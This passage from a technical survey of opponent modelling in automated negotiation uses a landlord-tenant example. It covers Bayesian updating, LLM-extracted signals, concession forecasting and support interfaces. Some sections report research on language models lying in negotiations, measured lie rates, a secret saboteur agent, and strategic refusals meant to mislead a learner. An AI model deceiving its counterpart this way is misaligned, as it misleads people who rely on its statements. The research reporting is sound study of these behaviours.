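An agent can also avoid estimating the other side's utility function. In *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains*, the agent compares deals that are about equally good for itself and proposes the one most similar to an offer it has received. When it can accept a combination that the other side proposed, it will usually keep that combination intact. It can still choose badly when it has to compromise, because a three-year furnished lease shares one option with each of the tenant's two offers.

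MiCRO, the strategy that concedes one deal at a time, ranks whole deals, so interactions between issues don't affect it. But the version that Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues describe must list every deal before the talks begin, which is impossible with 10^30 deals.

### A simple model or a richer one

An additive model is reasonable when interactions between issues are weak, or when the agent has no idea which issues interact. If the agent suspects a particular interaction, it can often test for it with only a few offers.

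Suppose the landlord thinks there is a 10% chance that the tenant has the preferences in the furniture table. Suppose also that the tenant picks offers at random from the deals they would accept, and that the first four are all either one year furnished or three years unfurnished. A tenant with those preferences and a reservation value of 0.6 would never offer anything else. A tenant with additive preferences would also accept at least one of the mixed deals, and the chance of it not appearing in four offers is at most (2/3)^4, or about 20%. The probability of an interaction therefore rises to at least

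0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36

and after eight such offers it would be at least 0.74.

This works because the landlord suspected that link from the start. Seven issues form 21 pairs. If each pair had the same 20% chance of producing such a pattern by accident, an agent that searched all of them after four offers would find about four links that don't exist. A landlord who has let flats before can ignore most of these pairs and watch the two or three that mattered to earlier tenants.

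## Adding what the other side says

An agent that infers the tenant's priorities from offers alone must assume something about how the tenant concedes. If the tenant says "the deposit matters most to us", the agent has direct evidence about an issue weight and doesn't need that assumption. With seven issues, this statement would provide 2.8 of the 12 bits still unknown after the opening offer, if the landlord fully believed it. A statement can also cover options the tenant has never proposed, or link two issues, as in "we only need furniture if we leave after a year".

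But the tenant can lie about their priorities without committing to anything. A misleading offer carries some risk, because the tenant has to live with its terms if the landlord accepts.

### From a sentence to a probability

Konishi and colleagues add messages to Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian model. Suppose the tenant and the landlord are negotiating over rent, lease length and a deposit of one, two or three months' rent. The tenant opened with $1,800 for one year and one month's deposit, and the landlord's agent assumes these are the tenant's favourite options. The tenant's ranking of the three issues is unknown, so the agent considers all six possible orders, giving the most important issue a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/6.

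In the fourth round the tenant says "the deposit matters most to us" and offers $1,800 for three years with one month's deposit. The agent then does the following:

1. A language model turns the sentence into a signal with a target and a stance. Here the target is the deposit and the stance is "prefer". A target can also be a single option, or a comparison between two issues or two options.
2. The agent applies Luce's choice rule, which makes the probability of naming an issue equal to that issue's share of the total weight. A tenant would therefore name the deposit with probability 1/2 if it ranks first, 1/3 if it ranks second and 1/6 if it ranks last.
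3. It compares the offer with the tenant's assumed target of 0.80, using the normal curve with σ = 0.1. The offer gives up everything on the lease, so it is worth 1 minus the weight of the lease.
4. It multiplies the two likelihoods for each order and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Order of importance | Words | Offer | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit, rent, lease | 0.500 | 0.946 | 0.473 | 0.44 |
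| Rent, deposit, lease | 0.333 | 0.946 | 0.315 | 0.30 |
| Deposit, lease, rent | 0.500 | 0.411 | 0.206 | 0.19 |
| Rent, lease, deposit | 0.167 | 0.411 | 0.069 | 0.06 |
| Lease, deposit, rent | 0.333 | 0.011 | 0.004 | below 0.01 |
| Lease, rent, deposit | 0.167 | 0.011 | 0.002 | below 0.01 |

The offer alone nearly rules out the lease as the tenant's top issue, but it leaves rent and the deposit equally likely, at 0.50 each, because the tenant held both fixed. Adding the tenant's sentence raises the deposit's probability from 0.50 to 0.64.

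This is a cautious reading of the statement because the signal records that the tenant cares about the deposit but drops the word "most". Under Luce's rule, a tenant who cares least about the deposit would still name it one time in six, so the sentence on its own would raise the probability from 0.33 to 0.50 and remove only 0.13 bits. If the language model instead recorded two comparisons (the deposit over rent, and the deposit over the lease), the probability would be 0.56, assuming that each comparison's likelihood is the deposit's share of the two weights.

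### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if words and offers are independent given the preferences, meaning that if the landlord already knew the tenant's preferences, hearing the tenant talk would not help predict the next offer. This assumption fails with real negotiators. A tenant who decides to fight over the deposit this week will both talk about it and refuse to move on it, and a bluffing tenant will deliberately make the words and offers agree. An agent that multiplies the likelihoods would count one decision as two pieces of evidence.

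Konishi and colleagues add to the overlap by instructing the language model to consider the proposed deals as well as the messages when it extracts signals, so some of the evidence attributed to the messages comes from offers. They also require the model to return at least one signal for every party, even if a party has revealed nothing.

Repetition causes a similar problem. If the tenant makes the same statement ten times and the agent treats each as new evidence, the agent's probability that the deposit matters most to the tenant rises from 0.33 to 0.98, although the landlord has learned nothing new since the first statement.

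Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, found that updating one message at a time can make estimates of the other side's priorities worse than a uniform guess. They used conversations in which two people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip, so each person had one of six possible orders of priority. A language model scored each order against only the newest message, and the system multiplied the scores over time. The estimates were much better when the model scored each order against the whole conversation so far. Cui and Lin did not use Luce's rule, so their result suggests a risk in Konishi and colleagues' method but does not test it directly.

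### Six parties and a sports park

Konishi and colleagues tested their method in a simulated negotiation over a sports park, with six parties and five issues. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 were acceptable to at least five parties, including the two that held a veto, and only three to all six. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played every party. Each negotiation lasted 24 rounds, and the last proposal decided the outcome. The table shows the share of 500 runs that ended in agreement. Partial agreement means that at least five parties agreed, including both veto holders.

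| Source of the preference estimates | Full, all parties estimate | Partial, all parties estimate | Full, only the leader estimates | Partial, only the leader estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and words | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Offers alone | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Language model directly | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Without any explicit estimates, the parties reached full agreement in 0.37 of the runs and partial agreement in 0.76. Modelling the offers raised full agreement to 0.56, and adding the words raised it by another 0.06, so most of the improvement came from the offers. With 500 runs per method, 0.06 is about two standard errors, so chance could just about explain it. When only the leader estimated preferences, words added 0.01, which is well within the range expected from chance. Partial agreement was slightly lower with words than without them in both arrangements.

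In 97% of the runs, even without explicit estimates, somebody proposed a deal that at least five parties could accept. But the leader often failed to choose such a deal for the final round.

Using the other parties' words as well as their offers also made the leader's estimates of their scores somewhat more accurate. The root mean squared error was 12.6 points with words and offers, 13.7 with offers alone and 12.8 when the language model estimated the scores directly (mean squared errors of 159, 189 and 163). The true scores ranged from 0 to 60.

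Results differed widely between the parties. Adding words reduced the error for four of the five other parties but raised it for the mayor, from 112 to 159. For the Environmental League, the direct estimate had an error of only 129, compared with 201 for the combined method and 324 for offers alone. This is probably because the league gave points to only two of the five issues. The Bayesian model ranks the issues and gives each some weight, so no profile in its hypothesis space fits the league, while a language model that writes down scores freely can assign zeros.

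The direct estimates were almost as accurate on average as the combined ones, and it is less clear why they led to so few agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method did well because its errors were more even across the parties. But estimating from offers alone produced the most uneven errors, and that method still came second in full agreement.

The test was also small, with only five issues. The agent tracked 120 orders of importance and 720 combinations of shapes, or 86,400 profiles, which an ordinary computer can update exactly. Using words does not slow the growth in the number of profiles as issues are added. Konishi and colleagues point to Hindriks and Tykhonov's approximation for larger problems but did not test it with words.

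### Asking a language model directly

A language model can also estimate the preferences directly from the negotiation, without a list of profiles. In *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) had models estimate issue weights and option scores from a history of offers. For an agent that has to act on such estimates, the more important question is whether the model can detect its own errors.

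Cui and Lin checked this in the camping conversations with the Brier score, which here is the average squared gap between the six probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct order and 0 for the others). A lower score is better, and giving every order a probability of 1/6 scores 0.139. The landlord's probabilities in the table above would score 0.07 if the first row were true and 0.12 if the second were.

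| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B scores each order against the whole conversation | 0.085 |
| A second 8B model, trained to imitate the first one's probabilities | 0.114 |
| Uniform guess | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B scores one message at a time (best setting) | 0.176 |
| A prompted 70-billion-parameter model | 0.194 |

The prompted model answered five times, and the share of answers that gave each order served as that order's probability. This method is prone to overconfidence because five matching answers give one order a probability of 1. A model trained on the correct answers picked the right order 45% of the time, far above chance, but it was also too confident when it was wrong, which resulted in a Brier score of 0.163.

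With five issues, the results are less encouraging. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations between language models with known issue weights, then asked a model what one side wanted. It named the top priority correctly 51% of the time, against 20% by chance. Across all the questions about the other side's preferences, the model was well calibrated on average, with a mean confidence of about 0.53 and an accuracy of about 54%. However, its confidence averaged 0.537 when it was right and 0.520 when it was wrong, so the confidence scores were almost no help in identifying which answers to doubt.

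The model also tended to attribute its own preferences to the other side. Li and colleagues showed it the same transcripts but changed its own preferences. It was right 67% of the time when its preferences matched the ones it had to infer, but only 52% when they were reversed. A landlord's agent with this bias would do worst when the tenant's priorities differ most from the landlord's, which is when the best trades are available. The paper doesn't name the models used, and a single model answered all the questions, so other models may do better.

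In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) simulated car sales with up to ten issues, using Qwen3-235B and, in a replication, DeepSeek-R1. They checked the models' written reasoning for beliefs about the other side's five most important preferences. Agents that had to infer these preferences from the conversation did better than chance, though some are easy to guess, since every seller wants a higher price. Agents that received a summary of the other side's priorities described them much more accurately but did not reliably get better deals.

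Newer models have trouble with verbal evidence too. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents bargained over price alone, so there were no issue weights to learn, but they had to estimate the other side's price limit, urgency and attitude. The leading models' estimates did not improve over ten rounds. All 13 models also gained less when the other side's messages reflected its true attitude than when the messages revealed little. Friendly messages led them to concede too much.

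### When the speaker has a reason to lie

Konishi and colleagues assume that speakers are broadly truthful. Suppose instead that the tenant is honest with probability q and otherwise reverses the priorities, so that a lying tenant names the deposit with probability 1/6 if it matters most and 1/2 if it matters least. The likelihood of "the deposit matters most to us" is then:

- q/2 + (1 − q)/6 if the deposit ranks first;
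- 1/3 if it ranks second;
- q/6 + (1 − q)/2 if it ranks last.

With q = 1, these are the values from Luce's rule. With q = 0.5, all three are 1/3 and the statement carries no information. If q is below 0.5, the landlord should take the statement as evidence that the deposit matters less, and an agent that always assumes honesty would move its probabilities in the wrong direction.

Language models lie often enough for it to matter. *PieArena* (2026) reports lie rates of 6.4% for o4-mini-high and 23.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in negotiations over several issues. When price was the only issue, the rates were 46.8% and 50.4%, probably because arguments about price rely on claims nobody can check, such as costs or rival quotes. Claims about priorities are also hard to check, except against the speaker's offers.

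A lie does harm only if it changes what the listener believes. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how much further from the truth each statement moves the listener's beliefs, on average. For example, if one statement raises the probability a landlord gives to the false claim that the deposit matters most to the tenant from 0.5 to 0.9, the measure is 0.4. In tests on older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, its correlation with human ratings of deception was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four alternatives. Konishi and colleagues did not test their method against deception, but researchers could use this measure to find out how far a lying opponent can mislead methods like theirs.

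Konishi and colleagues propose giving a party's statements less weight when they conflict with its offers. This would catch a tenant who falsely calls the deposit vital and then concedes it first, but not one whose offers are consistent with the lie.

Past dealings can help an agent judge how much to trust another party. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five parties negotiated repeatedly over five issues while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. In one version, each agent counted the good and bad behaviour it had seen from every other party and calculated a trust score from the counts. Without an adjustment for older evidence, the score is (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), so three good observations and one bad one give 0.67. If the landlord used that score as q, the tenant's statement would raise the probability that the deposit matters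 most from 0.33 to only 0.39.

The agents, which ran on models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, identified the saboteur within a few games. Trust scores raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the agents had instructions for using them. The scores mainly reflect whether a party obstructs agreement or breaks its word, so they may miss a tenant who is eager to sign but lies about the deposit.

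## Acting on an uncertain model

Most agents use an opponent model to choose among deals that are about equally good for themselves, proposing the one with the highest expected utility for the other side. Hindriks and Tykhonov built their agent around this rule. The agent holds its own target steady while it can find offers at that level that its model rates as better for the opponent, and lowers the target by a fixed step when it can't. The agent in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) learns its tactics from experience but still relies on a single estimate of the opponent's utility from Tunalı and colleagues' frequency model.

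Expected utility is an average over the opponent's possible preference profiles, so it doesn't show how much utility varies between them. An agent manages its uncertainty when that variation can change its actions, for instance by leading it to test a guess about the opponent's preferences before relying on it.

### When the average misleads

Suppose the landlord cares equally about the rent and the lease. The tenant is equally likely to be rent-minded, with a weight of 0.8 on rent and 0.2 on the lease, or freedom-minded, with those weights reversed. Both kinds of tenant score the middle option on each issue at 0.6 and refuse any deal worth less than 0.65.

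| Offer | Worth to landlord | Worth to rent-minded tenant | Worth to freedom-minded tenant | Average for tenant | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800, 3 years | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% |
| $1,900, 2 years | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| $2,000, 1 year | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 50% |
| $1,800, 2 years | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 100% |

The first three deals are worth the same to the landlord. Under the usual rule, the landlord's agent would propose $1,900 for two years because it has the highest average of the three, but either tenant would refuse it.

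A landlord who was certain that the tenant gave both issues a weight of 0.5 would calculate the same averages. That landlord should concede, because the tenant would refuse all three deals. The uncertain landlord should try $1,800 for three years or $2,000 for one, since each has an even chance of success. An agent that keeps only the averages can't tell which situation it is in.

### Aiming for acceptance

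One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the profiles under which the opponent would accept an offer, and choose the offer with the highest total. The agent then needs an estimate of the opponent's limit as well as its preferences. If the offers differ in value to the agent, it can maximise

a · u + (1 − a) · r

where a is the chance of acceptance, u is the agent's own utility and r is its reservation value. If the landlord's reservation value is 0.10 and there is time for only one more offer, $1,800 for three years has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30. The certain deal, $1,800 for two years, is worth 0.25.

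*A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) applies this formula to a negotiation with one issue and three options. Bo is suggesting a restaurant to Ace. Sushi is worth 0.9 to Bo and has a 20% chance of acceptance, Italian is worth 0.5 with a 40% chance, and fast food is worth 0.3 with a 90% chance. If Bo can make only one suggestion and has nothing to fall back on, fast food is best, with an expected utility of 0.27. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, sushi is best, with an expected utility of 0.34, because a refusal now leaves Bo with 0.2 instead of nothing.

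If Bo has time for two suggestions, the first should be sushi. The second should be fast food if there is no freezer meal, and Italian if there is one. Florijn and colleagues prove that an agent can find the best sequence by repeatedly adding the offer that most improves its expected utility, then making the offers in order, starting with the one it values most. Their proof assumes that a refusal doesn't change the chances that the remaining offers will be accepted. That assumption fails in the flat example, where a tenant who refuses $1,800 for three years must be freedom-minded, and so is certain to accept $2,000 for one year.

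### Forecasting the other side's concessions

The chance of acceptance also depends on how far the opponent will have conceded by then. Williams, Robu and colleagues (2011), in *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents*, forecast this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to past data and gives a margin of error for every point on it. The margin widens as the forecast extends further into the future. Their agent works as follows:

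1. It records how much the opponent's offers are worth to itself, keeping only the best offer from each ten-second window.
2. It forecasts the value of the opponent's offers for the rest of the negotiation, with a mean and a standard deviation for each moment.
3. It picks the moment at which the expected value of those offers, after any penalty for delay, is highest.
4. For that moment, it chooses the demand that maximises utility times the chance of acceptance, and concedes towards that demand in a straight line.
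5. It revises the plan after each window.

How much the agent demands depends on the width of its forecast. Suppose the forecast of the opponent's offers at the chosen moment has a mean of 0.60. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the best demand is about 0.56. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the best demand falls to about 0.48, because a demand of 0.56 would fail about a third of the time.

Williams and colleagues tested the agent in three scenarios from the 2010 ANAC tournament, with four, five and seven issues, with and without a penalty for delay. Against the tournament's top six agents, it averaged a normalised score of 0.846, compared with 0.688 for the runner-up. It did best in the largest scenario, where no other agent reached more than 62% of its score, but a few agents slightly outscored it in the smaller ones. The team's earlier agent, described in *IAMhaggler*, used Bayesian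 learning to choose its offers and scored 0.572. The new agent later came third in the 2011 tournament, according to *IAMhaggler2011*.

A risk-seeking version treated a utility u as if it were worth u⁴. With the mean of 0.60 and the standard deviation of 0.10, that would raise the demand from 0.48 to 0.58. This version's normalised score rose to 0.887, but its actual average utility fell from 0.492 to 0.459. It ranked higher because its tougher demands reduced most of its opponents' utility even more. Two copies negotiating with each other achieved 77% of the possible score, compared with 92% for two copies of the risk-neutral version.

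This agent manages its uncertainty about when the opponent will concede, but it has no model of the opponent's preferences. It picks at random among deals close to its target, or repeats the opponent's best offer once its target falls below that offer's value. *Automated Negotiation Based on Sparse Pseudo-Input Gaussian Processes*, by Chen, Bou Ammar and colleagues, presents a later agent, Dragon, that also forecasts the opponent's behaviour. Dragon beat leading agents from the 2011 and 2012 tournaments.

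### Preparing for the worst case

An agent may have a good list of profiles but little reason to trust the probabilities it assigns to them, which can depend heavily on the assumed concession rate. A cautious agent can ignore the probabilities and choose the offer whose worst result across the plausible profiles is least bad.

It has to apply this rule to its own result. If the landlord looked for the deal with the best worst case for the tenant among the three deals worth 0.50, the choice would be $1,900 for two years, which is worth 0.60 to both kinds of tenant and which both would refuse. The landlord's own worst cases, with one offer left, are:

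- 0.10 for each of the three deals worth 0.50, because at least one kind of tenant would refuse;
- 0.25 for $1,800 for two years, because both would accept.

The cautious landlord therefore offers $1,800 for two years. This offer gives up 0.05 of expected utility if the probabilities really are even, but it protects the landlord if that estimate is badly wrong.

With many issues, the list will nearly always include some profile under which the other side would refuse every offer the agent is willing to make. Every offer then has the same worst case, so the rule cannot choose between them. The agent could instead drop the least likely profiles and keep a set that holds, say, 95% of the probability, but then it has to rely on its probabilities again, at least roughly.

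### Making an offer to learn from the reply

If there is time for two offers, even the cautious landlord should start with the risky one, $1,800 for three years, and propose $2,000 for one year if the tenant refuses. Either kind of tenant accepts one of these offers, so the landlord is certain to get 0.50.

Part of this improvement comes from having a second try. A landlord who ignored the refusal and tossed a coin between the same two deals to choose the second offer would expect 0.40. The remaining 0.10 is the value of the information in the refusal.

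*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026), which is about planning in general, gives the standard way to include this in a decision. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the beliefs that the agent could hold after seeing the result:

value(action) = immediate reward + Σ P(reply) · value(updated belief)

The second term is usually discounted for delay. It can make a poor offer worth sending if the reply would improve later offers.

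Real replies are less clear, because a tenant may refuse the first offer in the hope of a better one. If a rent-minded tenant does this 40% of the time, a refusal still leaves a 29% chance that the tenant is rent-minded. The expected value of the two-offer plan falls from 0.50 to 0.42, and the landlord is no longer certain of a deal.

Considering every possible reply to every possible offer takes far too much computation in a large negotiation. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) compares full planning over beliefs with two methods that need less computation. In the first, the agent plans as if its current belief will never change, then plans again after each move. In the second, it works out the best response to each type of opponent and combines these responses according to the probability of each type. Both methods use the current probabilities, but neither accounts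 for what the agent would learn from making an offer.

An agent that can send messages may also ask the other side about its preferences. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a language-model agent that does this early in the negotiation, then checks the answers against the other side's behaviour. If the reply is unclear, the agent assumes that the other side's preferences are the opposite of its own until it learns more. This lets the agent act, but on a single guess that doesn't reflect its uncertainty.

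### Sending several offers at once

The landlord could also offer the tenant a choice between $1,800 for three years and $2,000 for one year. Both are worth 0.50 to the landlord, and each kind of tenant would accept one of them. With only one round left, this plan is worth 0.50, compared with 0.30 for the best single offer. Human negotiators use the same technique, usually with no more than three offers at a time.

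The choice also means the landlord doesn't have to assume a concession rate, because the tenant compares both offers in the same round. The landlord learns which offer is better for the tenant even if the tenant accepts neither.

A choice between two offers gives at most 1 bit of information, and a choice among three at most 1.6 bits. With seven issues, the landlord would need at least eight choices among three offers to learn the tenant's complete ranking of them. Asking about the one or two trades that would bring the landlord the most is more practical.

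The standard alternating-offers protocol allows only one offer per turn, but an agent can send several offers it values equally one after another and watch whether the other side's counteroffers move towards any of them. This takes more rounds, and the other side may concede in the meantime, which again makes it somewhat harder to tell its preferences from its concessions.

### When the model is not learning

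Hindriks and Tykhonov suggested that an agent whose model isn't learning should hold firm and wait for a good offer. With two issues and three possible shapes for each, the 18 profiles start with an entropy of 4.2 bits. An agent might start holding firm if the entropy was still above 4 bits after ten offers.

This works well against a tenant who proposes deals at random. Three of the nine deals are worth at least 0.75 to this landlord, so there is an 87% chance one of them appears within five offers and a 98% chance within ten. The landlord would do better by waiting than settling for 0.50.

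The suggestion works badly against a tenant who repeats the same offer because it is the tenant's limit. The agent learns little from this tenant either, but waiting will not produce a deal, so the agent should also check whether the offers vary. Hindriks and Tykhonov did not test the suggestion in their experiments, which had four, five and ten issues.

In a later experiment with ten issues, the agent in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* never reached a deal with an opponent called Nice Tit-for-Tat. Neither agent conceded enough to satisfy the other, and the deadline was too distant to matter. Nice Tit-for-Tat's own model had also led it to overestimate what it could get.

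### Agents that plan with beliefs

Before each offer, the same tree-search agent simulates about 50,000 continuations of the negotiation and favours the offers that led to good results. It draws the opponent's future bids from a Gaussian-process forecast, so a more uncertain forecast produces more varied simulations. But it averages its hypotheses about the opponent's preferences into one utility function before simulating. Using a different hypothesis for each continuation would make the simulations reflect its uncertainty about those preferences too. The agent beat a random opponent and a simple tit-for-tat opponent when there were 10 billion possible deals, but it needed about three minutes for each offer, so it is of little use when the deadline is short.

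*EpiAgent* (2026) keeps a belief about the opponent's bargaining style and draws one hypothesis from it before each action. An agent in doubt therefore acts on different guesses at different times. The tests covered poker and a negotiation over price alone, with three possible styles. Researchers compared the agent's learned beliefs with random guesses and with the truth:

| Belief given to the agent | Reward in first role | Reward in second role |
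|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.009 | 0.406 |
| Learned | 0.160 | 0.429 |
| True style | 0.197 | 0.506 |

In the first role, learning the other side's preferences achieved 80% of the gain from knowing them exactly, but in the second role it achieved only 23%. The experiment shows that better guesses about those preferences help. It doesn't compare drawing a hypothesis from the belief with always using the most likely one, so it doesn't show whether the spread of the belief made any difference.

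Zhang and colleagues propose a way to find out where an agent loses utility, also in negotiations over price alone. They run the same negotiation with the agent's own beliefs, with the correct probabilities, and with the opponent's true type. The difference between the first two results measures the loss from poor inference, and the difference between the last two measures the loss from the remaining uncertainty. Any further shortfall from the best possible play comes from failing to act on what the agent knows. The landlord with one offer left has an expected utility of 0.30 with the correct probabilities and 0.50 with the opponent's true type, so the remaining uncertainty lowers expected utility by 0.20.

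Some language models make poor use of what they know about the other side's preferences. Cosentino and colleagues simulated car sales with ten issues and found that telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's utility and lowered the seller's. The informed sellers tended to accommodate the buyers without getting enough in return. Making the agents name a concession and a matching demand before each offer did not make the agreements more efficient. An agent that gains nothing from being told the other side's priorities is unlikely to gain from estimating them more accurately.

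### What probing costs

Every offer made to learn the other side's preferences uses up a turn. An agent negotiating with a person has the most to gain from such offers but the fewest chances to make them.

Probing also reveals the agent's own preferences. If the tenant knows that the landlord values $1,800 for three years and $2,000 for one year equally, the tenant can infer that rent and lease length have equal weight for the landlord.

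In *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, Buron, Ductor and Guessoum (2018) studied price-only negotiations in which agents bargain partly to collect information for later talks. They assumed that a "curious" buyer's maximum price rises with the number of proposals, k, while the maximum of a "secretive" buyer, who dislikes revealing information, falls. They multiplied the curious buyer's original maximum by logₙ(n + k) and divided the secretive buyer's by the same factor. With n = 100, for example, 100 proposals would raise the curious buyer's maximum by 15% and lower the secretive buyer's by 13%.

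A curious agent benefits even when the talks fail, so it can prolong them and then walk away. Buron and colleagues tested three changes to the protocol: a trusted third party checks in advance that a deal is possible, the number of messages is limited to 500, and agents that fail to agree must trade at the limits they declared, with the community taking the difference as a penalty. In simulations with 10,000 random draws for each pairing, the changes together cut curious agents' gains by about a sixth and quadrupled those of ordinary agents. The message limit alone did little.

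These results depend on the assumed value of information. None of the simulated agents built an opponent model, so the experiment shows how agents would behave if information were worth that much, but does not test whether it is. The changes also leave a loophole, because an agent can declare a stricter limit than its real one to be matched only with opponents who will give it a good deal.

An opponent that knows it is being modelled can also choose its replies to mislead the agent. Suppose the landlord sends the two equally good offers and plans to offer $1,800 for two years if the tenant refuses both. A rent-minded tenant who guesses this will refuse, because the fallback is worth 0.92 to the tenant and the better of the two offers only 0.80. The landlord then concludes from the refusal that the tenant's limit was higher than expected, makes the fallback offer, and ends up with 0.25 instead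 of 0.50.

*Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) describes agents that do this systematically in simple games outside negotiation. Such an agent predicts how its opponent will learn from each move and chooses its own moves partly to steer that learning. A negotiating agent can protect itself by allowing for strategic refusals in its model and by not conceding automatically after a failed probe. However, it then learns less from an honest refusal and takes longer to make a concession that an honest tenant needs.

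## What negotiation interfaces show their users

An agent can use the probabilities in its opponent model directly, but a person negotiating with the help of software can allow for uncertainty about the other side's preferences only if the designers show some of it on the screen.

People could use help working out the other side's priorities. In a study reported in *An Intelligent Tutoring System's Approach for Negotiation Training* (Johnson, 2021), people had ten minutes to divide gold, iron, spices and bananas with a software agent, then ranked the agent's priorities. Across 477 negotiations, a simple model that used the agent's offers and statements was more accurate than the people, although an agent made only about three offers and three statements of preference per negotiation. The most accurate third of the participants did as well as the model, and the rest did much worse. *Assessing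 Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating* (Johnson, Roediger and colleagues, 2019) identifies several mistakes behind such results, including failing to draw out useful information and failing to use it once obtained.

### Graphs of past offers

Inspire, a web-based system that Kersten and Noronha described in 1999, records the talks for its users. Before the talks, each user rates the issues and options, and the system turns the ratings into a utility function. During the talks, a graph shows both sides' offers in order, and the height of each point shows the offer's value to the user.

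Suppose the landlord uses such a graph, and the tenant offers $1,800 for one year, then for two years, then for three. The landlord's weights are 0.3 for rent and 0.7 for the lease, so the tenant's line climbs from 0 to 0.35 to 0.70. This looks like a large concession, but the tenant's weights are the reverse, so the tenant has given up only 0.30. The graph accurately plots only what the offers are worth to the landlord, and a landlord who takes the steep line as a sign of eagerness will misjudge how much further the tenant can go.

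After the parties have agreed on a deal, Inspire uses the ratings both have entered to check whether it is Pareto optimal, and proposes better deals if it isn't. This needs no opponent model, but it works only if both parties use the system and rate the issues honestly.

Gettinger and Koeszegi studied graphical aids for electronic negotiation in 2014. *From Overload to Convergence* cites their work and the Inspire paper for the finding that such aids improve outcomes by helping people recognise beneficial exchanges. A graph of the user's own utility shows only whether an exchange benefits the user, but it has to benefit the other side too. To show both during the talks, the software needs an estimate of what the other side wants.

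### From offer to picture in the Pocket Negotiator

The Pocket Negotiator, a support system from Delft University of Technology, draws that fuller picture. Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator*, describe how it goes from an offer to a plot and a piece of advice:

1. Before the bidding, the user moves sliders to show how much various interests matter, such as family life or wealth, and how strongly each interest affects each issue. The system urges the user to describe the other side as well, and supplies a starting profile for each role.
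2. The system converts the slider positions into an additive utility function for each side.
3. When the other side makes a bid, the user types it in. A frequency model updates the estimate of the other side's profile.
4. The system combines the user's profile with this single estimated profile to work out an approximate Pareto frontier.
5. It plots the bids on a chart of the two sides' utilities. A green area marks deals that are good for both sides and a red area marks deals that are bad for both.
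6. The user can click on a point on the frontier or ask for a suggested bid, which appears as a dot on the chart. The user may change any issue before sending the bid. The system also advises whether to accept the other side's latest one.

Some uncertainty disappears in the second step. To find the weight of an issue, the system multiplies the importance of each interest by that interest's effect on the issue, then adds up the results. Suppose the landlord has no idea whether the tenant cares more about saving money or about being free to move, and leaves both sliders in the middle. If saving money affects rent and lease length in the proportions 0.9 to 0.1, and freedom to move does the reverse, the tenant's estimated weight on rent is

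0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The sliders have no position for "I don't know", so a landlord who is unsure what the tenant cares about could set them the same way as one who knows the tenant cares equally about both issues. Jonker and colleagues acknowledge that users enter only relative importance and that the system treats the slider positions as numbers. They justify this by saying that it preserves the user's rankings.

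The system can also run other agents, including Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian agent, which tracks many profiles. But this kind of chart can show only one estimated utility per deal, so the user would still see an average without its spread.

### One misjudged weight

Suppose the landlord knows the tenant's favourite options and is unsure only about the weights. The tenant offers $1,800 for one year, then $1,900 for one year, then returns to $1,800 because the extra rent is too much. The rent has changed twice while the lease length has stayed the same. Under the HardHeaded agent's counting rule, with the same step of 0.1 as before, the system's estimate of the tenant's weight on rent falls from 0.50 to 0.41, although the true weight is 0.70.

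| Deal | Worth to landlord | Estimated worth to tenant | True worth to tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800, 3 years | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| $1,900, 2 years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $2,000, 1 year | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

On the chart, the dot for $1,800 for three years is 0.29 too low, so the even compromise, $1,900 for two years, appears to lie on the Pareto frontier. It also seems to be the only one of the nine deals worth at least half the maximum to both sides. A landlord who wanted a fair agreement would probably click on it. If the tenant accepted, each would get 0.50 when both could have had 0.70.

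The chart would not show the landlord that the estimate is based on only three offers. The dots and the frontier would look just as precise if it were based on three hundred.

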